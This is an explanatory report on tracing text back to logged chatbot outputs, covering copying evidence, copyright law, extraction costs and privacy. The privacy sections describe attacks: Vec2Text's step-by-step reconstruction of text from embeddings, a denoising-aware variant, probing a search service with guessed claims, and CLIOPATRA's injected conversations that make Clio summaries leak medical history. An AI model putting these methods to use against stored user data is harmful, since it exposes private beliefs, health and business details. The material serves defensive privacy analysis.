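Scholars who trace how manuscripts descend from one another have long used shared errors as evidence. If two copies have the same correct word, each may have preserved it from the original, so the match is weak evidence of a closer link between them. If they have the same senseless word, one scribe probably copied the other's manuscript, or both copied a lost manuscript that already contained the error. A shared error is strong evidence only if two scribes would be unlikely to make it independently. Scribes often skip from one occurrence of a word to the next and omit the text in between, so editors give such omissions less weight.

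The same reasoning applies to a false statement in an AI output. Suppose the umbrella answer had falsely claimed that Rotterdam tried the scheme in 2011, and the column repeated the claim. The columnist couldn't have got it from seeing the trial or reading an accurate report, because there was no trial.

Different models make some of the same errors, though. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would match 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

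An invented event can vary in far more ways than a choice among three wrong options, so two models would probably produce the same city and year less often. But the provider should check whether Rotterdam also appears in rival models' output before it attributes the error to its own model.

Differences are useful too. If the column includes a true detail that is in an old article but not in the umbrella answer, the columnist must have had another source. This is one of the few ways the texts alone can help show whether the column drew on the answer or both drew on a common source.

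### Planted entries

Publishers of maps and reference works have sometimes planted errors to detect copying, but a planted detail is strong evidence only until other people start to repeat it. In the 1930s, the mapmakers at General Drafting put an invented hamlet called Agloe on a map of New York State. When Agloe later appeared on a Rand McNally map, it looked like proof of copying. But according to the usual account, someone had since seen the name on a map and opened an Agloe General Store at the spot, so Rand McNally could say that the place existed.

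A chatbot provider could plant details in the same way, but it would be giving its users false information. The details would also survive copying better than retelling, since Bartlett's readers tended to drop or normalise the details that seemed odd. The provider could avoid the falsehood by planting a harmless but unusual choice instead, such as a particular example or order of points, but people retelling the text would still tend to forget it.

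Proof of copying doesn't settle whether the copying was wrong. In *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 US Supreme Court case, a telephone company had put four invented listings in its directory. The same listings appeared in a rival's directory, which showed that the rival had copied. The company still lost, because copyright doesn't protect facts such as names and telephone numbers.

### Copying and infringement

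US courts treat copying and infringement as separate questions. A federal appeals court explained the difference in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a case about whether "Stairway to Heaven" copied an earlier song called "Taurus". To prove copying without direct evidence, the person suing must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share similarities better explained by copying than by "coincidence, independent creation, or prior common source". These similarities may include material that copyright doesn't protect, such as a common musical device or, in the umbrella example, an idea.

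To prove infringement, the person suing must also show that the works are substantially similar in their protected expression. The jury found that two members of Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus", and one of them, Jimmy Page, admitted to owning the album. But it found that the songs were not similar enough in the original elements of "Taurus", so the claim failed.

The court also abolished a rule under which strong evidence of access lowered the amount of similarity required. It said the rule defied logic, and the confusion arose partly because earlier courts had not made clear whether it applied to copying or to infringement. Under the odds formula, stronger evidence of access does reduce the similarity needed to show derivation. A provider that knows the columnist received the umbrella answer, for example, needs less similarity to conclude that the column derives from it. But access doesn't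 make the wording of the two texts more alike, so it has no bearing on whether the column takes too much from the answer.

Judge Learned Hand considered how to separate ideas from expression in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). Nichols said that the film *The Cohens and the Kellys* had copied her play *Abie's Irish Rose*. Both were comedies about a Jewish and an Irish family whose children marry. Hand observed that "a great number of patterns of increasing generality" fit any play as one leaves out more of its incidents. At some point the pattern becomes so general that it is only an idea, which anyone may use. Hand thought nobody would ever be able to fix that point exactly.

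In this case the works shared only a quarrel between the fathers, the marriage, the birth of grandchildren and a reconciliation. Hand was willing to assume that the film-makers had taken these from the play, but still found no infringement. Likewise, even conclusive proof that the umbrella columnist took the test of trust from the chatbot wouldn't by itself show infringement, because the columnist took an idea and almost none of the wording.

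A provenance search also has to choose how general an idea to match. Hand wanted to leave ideas free for other writers, whereas a provider needs to keep p small. An idea can be too general for copyright to protect and still be rare enough to be good evidence of derivation. The umbrella test would be an example if hardly anyone thought of it unaided.

The playwright had supported her case with a method close to modern idea extraction. As proof, she listed the parallel emotions of four characters that the works had in common. Hand replied that labels such as "love" and "anger" were too general to be useful. The father in the play adores his son, for example, while the father in the film shows his daughter affection only once. An extractor that reduced both characters to "a father who loves his child" would match two men who behave quite differently.

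## What idea matching costs in computing and privacy

To match ideas, a provider has to extract propositions from the suspect passage and from logged outputs. It can choose when to extract them from the outputs, and the timing affects how much it spends on computing, how much private material it accumulates and which sources it can find.

### Three designs

In full extraction, the most thorough design, the provider extracts the propositions from every output when storing it and gives each one its own entry in the index. If the umbrella answer were one of ten suggestions in a long output, its claim that return rates would show distrust would still have its own vector, which the newspaper column's second claim could match. The search would miss the source if the extractor left that claim out or worded it too differently. The provider must also process billions of outputs that nobody will ever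 ask about.

With query extraction, the provider leaves the log as it is, splits the suspect passage into propositions, and searches the log once for each one. This takes almost no extra storage, but a long output still has one vector for all ten suggestions, so a single borrowed idea remains hard to find. Cutting the outputs into chunks helps. Chen and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues tested proposition search with split documents and whole queries, so their results don't show how well query extraction would work.

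With shortlist extraction, a passage search picks perhaps 100 outputs, and the extractor processes only those. The cost depends on the number of searches instead of the size of the log. But if the passage search leaves the source off the shortlist, the extractor never processes it. The hit rate is therefore

P(found) = P(on the shortlist) × P(recognised, if on the shortlist)

The judge can only recognise sources that the search retrieves, so the hit rate can't exceed the share retrieved. In the TREC competition, one embedding model placed 55% of the targets in its first 1,000 results. If search did equally well on retellings, a perfect extractor and judge would still find only 55% of the sources. With a judge that recognised 89% of the retrieved sources, the figure would fall to 49%.

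A longer shortlist raises the limit, but extraction then takes proportionally more computing. *Idea2Prior*, a system that finds papers from descriptions of ideas, passes at most 60 candidates to its final model, and Yang and colleagues warn that a relevant paper can drop out before that point.

The provider can also combine designs by searching with both the whole suspect passage and each of its propositions, merging the results into one shortlist, and having a model read the shortlisted outputs. This raises the limit whenever searching with a proposition finds a source that searching with the whole passage missed.

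### An illustrative budget

The following figures are assumptions chosen to show the scale of the costs. A provider logs one billion outputs a day, each 400 tokens long. A small model reads them at $0.10 per million tokens and writes propositions of the same total length at $0.40 per million, the prices Google charged for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2025.

- Reading: 400 billion tokens × $0.10 per million = $40,000 a day
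- Writing: 400 billion tokens × $0.40 per million = $160,000 a day

Extraction costs a total of $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year, which is $0.0002 per output. If the provider charged $10 per million tokens for the original answers, each answer would bring in $0.004, so extraction would cost 5% of that revenue.

Two of these assumptions are slightly too favourable. The model also has to read its instructions, which at 300 tokens per output would add $30,000 a day unless the provider could reuse the processing. Propositions also tend to be longer in total than their source because they repeat names and context. Chen and colleagues' Wikipedia propositions contained about 20% more words than the passages, and the same increase here would add another $32,000 a day. However, a provider that runs its own model pays less than the list price.

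The number of messages matters more. The title of the United Nations University summary includes a 2025 figure of 2.5 billion messages a day. If each message received one answer of this length, the basic cost would be $500,000 a day.

Now suppose that each vector has 1,536 numbers stored in one byte each, and that an output yields 15 propositions:

- One vector per output: 1 billion × 1,536 bytes = 1.5 TB a day
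- One vector per proposition: 15 billion × 1,536 bytes = 23 TB a day

With the usual four bytes per number, both figures would be four times as large. Fifteen propositions is also a low estimate for a 400-token answer, which has about 300 words. At the density Chen and colleagues found in Wikipedia, an answer of that length would contain about 32 propositions, and the provider would have to store 49 TB a day unless it merged or discarded about half of them.

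Storage is still much cheaper than extraction. A year of proposition vectors at 23 TB a day comes to 8.4 million gigabytes. At an assumed $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $168,000 a month, less than the cost of one day of extraction. Fast search requires more expensive memory, so the actual difference in cost would be smaller.

The table applies these figures to the three designs, assuming a suspect passage that also has 400 tokens and 15 propositions, and a shortlist of 100 outputs.

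| Design | Extraction for the log | Extraction per search | New vectors per day | Vector comparisons per logged output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full extraction | $200,000 a day | $0.0002 | 23 TB | 225 |
| Query extraction | None | $0.0002 | 1.5 TB | 15 |
| Shortlist extraction | None | $0.02 | 1.5 TB | 1 |

Full extraction requires the most fixed computation and also the most per comparison, because each of the passage's 15 propositions has to be compared with each of the output's 15. Approximate search software can skip most of these comparisons, but it may miss the source.

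At $0.02 per search, shortlist extraction costs less than full extraction unless the provider runs more than 10 million searches a day. A university could check 50,000 essays for $1,000. However, a model could instead compare the suspect passage directly with each of the 100 shortlisted outputs for about $0.008, less than half the cost of extraction. Either method can find a source only if it is on the shortlist. Extraction at this stage is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the judgment more accurate or easier to check.

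### Reducing the bill

A provider can skip outputs that are unlikely to contain an idea worth tracing, such as greetings, translations and routine code. It can also extract ideas only once from each group of near-identical answers and sample the remaining outputs. The next table assumes that 40% of outputs are trivial and that a quarter of the others duplicate another output.

| Outputs processed | Number per day | Extraction per day | Proposition vectors per day |
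| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1 billion | $200,000 | 23.0 TB |
| Without trivial outputs | 600 million | $120,000 | 13.8 TB |
| Also without duplicates | 450 million | $90,000 | 10.4 TB |
| A tenth of those | 45 million | $9,000 | 1.0 TB |

Removing duplicates loses the least information, provided the log still records every account that received a copy. The provider needs that record to tell who could have read the idea. Skipping trivial outputs requires a good filter. For example, a rule that ignored outputs under 50 words would discard the umbrella answer, which has only 34.

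Sampling one output in ten cuts the hit rate to a tenth, for example from 80% to 8%. Sampling works better for finding out whether the model tends to produce an idea. If ten separate outputs contain the idea, the sample has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one of them. Sampling can also estimate, with little computation, how common ordinary ideas are, which the rarity weights require.

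Writing costs four times as much as reading in this budget, so the provider could save money by asking for fewer propositions. If the model wrote only the three most distinctive claims, in about 60 tokens, the bill would fall from $200,000 to $64,000. But the model would have to select those claims without access to the rest of the log, and it might select the claim about lending umbrellas over the one about measuring trust.

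### Reported costs and running times

Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its Claude models, is the closest to full extraction among systems with a published price. A small model writes a short summary of each conversation, the system groups similar summaries, and a larger model labels the groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Clio* that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about $0.0005 each.

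The summaries account for $45 of this. The estimate assumes conversations of 1,000 tokens, instructions of 300 tokens and summaries of 100 tokens, at Claude 3 Haiku's prices of $0.25 per million tokens read and $1.25 per million written. Rewriting each conversation in full as propositions would have cost about $158 instead. At the lower prices in the budget above, the summaries would cost $17.

People checked 200 of these summaries and judged 96% of them accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. A provenance search that relied on these summaries would miss the ideas in those requests, which full extraction is meant to preserve.

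StructSim, which compares ideas by purpose, mechanism and implementation, also follows the full-extraction design. According to Yang and colleagues, it makes one model call per idea, and later comparisons need only vector arithmetic. The log in the budget would still require a billion calls a day.

The number of calls also does not include the work of grouping items into concepts, which StructSim does using the distances between all pairs. If each of the 220 ideas in a test set had two mechanisms, the mechanisms would form fewer than 100,000 pairs. A billion mechanisms would form about 500 million billion pairs, so a provider would need another way to group them.

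For passage search, Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's outputs would take up 5 TB a month, based on two billion visits of 500 tokens each. The billion outputs a day in the budget would take up about 60 TB a month. Krishna and colleagues also found that searching 15 million outputs took one second on a 14-core processor similar to a laptop's, and extrapolated that searching a month of ChatGPT's outputs would take 130 seconds.

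By the same calculation, searching a year of outputs in the budget would take nearly seven hours on that processor. The work is easy to divide, so 10,000 such processors could in principle finish in under three seconds. Krishna and colleagues also suggest letting users restrict the search by date. A teacher could search only the weeks between setting and collecting an essay, which would reduce the work and the number of accidental matches. Choosing dates is harder for a newspaper column, because the writer may have read the AI's answer long before writing the column.

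Yang and colleagues report in *Idea2Prior* that a more elaborate search took an average of 8 minutes 53 seconds per run, excluding failed runs that they replaced. The average cost was $0.0945 per task, measured on a separate sample of nine queries. Each run used about 388,000 tokens on average, though the true figure is higher because 1,491 requests across the 30 runs had no usage records.

*Idea2Prior*'s running time is probably a poor guide to how long a log search would take, since it queries outside databases and downloads papers. Its cost of $0.0945 per search is more informative. At that price, extracting ideas from every output would break even with such a system at about 2.1 million searches a day. Unless a provider expects that many searches, full extraction makes sense only if it finds sources that the cheaper designs miss.

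### What a list of ideas reveals

The log already contains private text, but extraction makes it easier to search and understand. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to tell her sister she is leaving their church. The chatbot suggests, "You could say you stopped believing years ago and only kept going for Dad." A good extractor replaces the pronouns and adds context, producing "The user stopped believing in God years ago" and "The user attended church for her father's sake." These are clear statements about her religion, and anyone with access to the index could search for others like them.

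The list can also misrepresent what people believe. A student who asks for arguments against immigration to prepare for a debate may hold the opposite view, but the extracted claims could omit the purpose of the request. European data protection law gives special protection to data that reveals political opinions or religious beliefs, so this index needs a stronger legal justification than an index of recipes would.

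Unpublished work raises a similar problem. An engineer might ask a chatbot to check an invention before applying for a patent. The central mechanism may be spread over several messages full of calculations, but an index organised by mechanism would state it in one plain sentence and place it next to competitors' ideas for the same problem.

Clio avoids much of this by discarding distinctive information. One model leaves private details out of its summaries, and the system drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. Another model then removes any group whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the resulting descriptions of 5,000 conversations.

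A provenance search can't use the same protection, because it looks for rare ideas. In the earlier invented figures, only ten outputs in a billion use umbrella returns to measure trust. Clio would either drop such a small group or absorb it into a larger one about libraries.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker who adds conversations to Clio's data can sometimes make even its summaries reveal a particular person's medical history. The researchers tested a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical conversations, not Anthropic's live system. In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot in which outside researchers could use Clio, and reported that its privacy auditors had been unable to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover attackers among the researchers or their acquaintances. An index of individual claims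 would offer even less privacy protection, because it couldn't hide them in groups.

### Turning vectors back into text

A provider might hope to solve the problem by deleting the text and keeping only the vectors. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this doesn't make the content private. Their attack, Vec2Text, works in four steps:

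1. A model trained on pairs of texts and vectors guesses the text behind a vector.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model to get its vector.
3. A second model receives the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and writes a corrected guess.
4. The attacker repeats the second and third steps, keeping the guesses whose vectors come closest to the target.

With one embedding model, the attack's first guess never exactly matched a 32-token text, but after 50 rounds of correction the attack recovered 92% of these texts word for word. An inexact reconstruction can also expose private facts. In a test on medical notes containing invented names, the attack recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

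Short texts are much easier to recover. For an OpenAI embedding model, the attack recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens and 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens. Propositions are even shorter, so replacing one vector for a 400-token answer with 15 vectors for single claims makes the stored data larger and easier to turn back into text.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the attack's main results but found that the attacking model has to suit the length of the text. A version trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token texts. This limit does little to protect a proposition index, because its entries are all short and one attacking model would suit most of them.

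In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to recover texts of 60 to 80 characters from their embeddings. An idea such as "The return rates of lent umbrellas would show where people have lost trust" falls in that range, at 74 characters. With at most five rounds of correction, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from text-embedding-3-small, the model StructSim uses. They suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health questions easier. An unusual claim about umbrellas might be harder to recover, but the tests didn't focus on such claims.

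All the attacks reviewed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) require either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their vectors. A provider that uses a private embedding model is therefore safer than one that uses a public service, at least against a thief who has only the vectors. An employee or hacker who can also run the model has the access required for an attack.

### Disguising the vectors

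One defence is to add random noise to each vector. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount lowered search quality by only about 2% but reduced the quality of the reconstructions to 13% of its original level. Noise weakens the attack because the attack compares the noisy target with the vector of each guess. If the embedding service adds noise to both, the difference between them includes the noise from each.

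In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built an attack that first learns to remove the noise without seeing a clean vector. On noisy vectors, its reconstructions scored about two and a half times as high as Vec2Text's for overlap with the original wording. The attacker needs to query the noisy embedding service and estimate how much noise it adds, so adding noise as a defence also depends on restricting access to the model.

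Another defence is to store each number in a vector less precisely. Seputis and colleagues reduced the numbers to 8 bits, which barely affected search. On a collection of arguments, the reconstruction score fell from 59.1 to 19.0 out of 100. On Quora questions, which average about 16 tokens, it fell only from 35.9 to 27.3, so the protection was weakest for texts close in length to propositions. An attacker could also train a model on 8-bit vectors, but this experiment didn't test that.

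Multiplying every vector by a secret number provides no privacy. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo it by dividing each vector by its length. The search would still work because cosine similarity does the same division.

### What a search service gives away

Someone who can't steal the index may still learn from it by searching it. Suppose an investor submits the sentence "Harbour Foods will close its Leeds factory in March" to a provider's search service. A match suggests that someone, perhaps a manager at the company, has discussed the closure with the chatbot.

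Passage search offers some protection here because a guess at the content has to resemble a whole output. Idea matching removes much of that protection. It is designed to find one claim in any wording, so a short guess is enough. The investor can also vary the claim to find out which factory will close and when. In principle, 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the provider could open the service only to people it trusts, such as teachers who have agreed not to misuse it, and limit the number of searches. These restrictions also make it harder for a writer to keep revising a text until it no longer matches. Each search works as well as before, but the restrictions exclude people with good reasons to search, including a student who wants to contest an accusation.

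Another suggestion is for the service to answer only yes or no. This hides the text of other people's conversations, but the investor in the example needs only a yes. It also prevents an honest user from checking the match. A teacher couldn't tell whether an essay matched because the student copied an answer or because someone pasted the finished essay into the chatbot. A reviewer at the provider could check the dates and the prompt before the service replies, but then another person would read the conversation. Requiring a minimum length, such as 50 words, would make guessing harder but exclude the 23-word umbrella column.

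Krishna and colleagues also mention differential privacy, which adds randomness to the answers so that they depend very little on any one record. Formally, adding a record to the log may change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For a passage derived from a single logged output, this requires

P(yes, with the source in the log) ≤ e^ε × P(yes, without it)

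The left side is the hit rate, and the probability on the right is the chance of an accidental match. If that chance is 1% and ε is 1, a fairly strong guarantee, the hit rate can't exceed 2.7%. Raising the hit rate to 80% requires an ε of at least ln 80, or about 4.4. If the chance of an accidental match must also fall to 0.01%, ε has to be about 9, which guarantees very little privacy. Repeated searches add to the privacy loss. Differential privacy is therefore a poor fit for a search whose answer should depend on one record.

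### Encryption and deletion

Ordinary encryption protects the log if someone steals the disks. It hardly affects the search, because the provider holds the key and can decrypt the data. For the same reason, it doesn't protect users from the provider's staff or from a court order. If only the users held the keys, encryption would protect them from both, but the provider couldn't search the log.

Cryptographers have developed ways to compute with encrypted data, and cosine similarity needs only simple arithmetic. However, a search that hides which records are relevant generally has to process all of them, and each operation takes far longer than it would on unencrypted data. This may be practical for a small collection, but it would take a great deal of computing for billions of outputs.

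Deleting stored outputs protects privacy most clearly but harms the search most. If the provider deletes outputs after 30 days and half of all retellings appear after that, no search can find more than half of the sources. Keeping the propositions or vectors would allow the search to continue, but it would still expose private content, since anyone can read the propositions and an attacker may be able to reconstruct text from the vectors. When a user deletes a conversation, the provider should therefore also delete everything extracted from it, including entries in backups. This is harder when duplicate answers share an entry, because other users may have received the same text.

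### Retention rules and court orders

Providers keep conversations for widely different periods. In 2023, as Krishna and colleagues note, OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations for at least 30 days even if the user had opted out of chat history. By late 2025, ChatGPT kept ordinary conversations until the user deleted them, then normally removed them within 30 days. Google's Gemini app kept conversations for 18 months by default. Anthropic kept them for up to five years if users allowed it to train models on them, and otherwise for 30 days after deletion. Some business customers have agreements that the provider will retain nothing, and Tamkin and colleagues excluded these accounts from Clio.

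A search could therefore find one user's conversation from three years ago but miss another's from last month, depending on their settings. Permission to store a conversation doesn't automatically include permission to search it for the source of someone else's text. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that collects personal data for one purpose can't freely use it for an incompatible one.

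Courts can override a company's usual practice of deleting logs. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. She issued the order in the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against the company. The requirement to preserve new logs ended that September, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

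In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for the whole sample in January 2026. A provider therefore can't assume that a good search tool will let it show a court a few matches and keep the rest of its log private. Removing names gives less protection when the text contains a distinctive idea or life story.

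The European code on marking AI-generated content lists logging only as an option, so it doesn't settle how long providers should keep logs. This weakens one legal argument for keeping outputs after a user asks to have them deleted. Krishna and colleagues suggested in 2023 that detecting AI text might justify a temporary exception to the GDPR's right to erasure, possibly because a future law would require it. An optional measure in a voluntary code creates no such requirement, so a provider that wants to keep an output against its user's wishes needs another legal ground, such as a court order or a specific legal claim.
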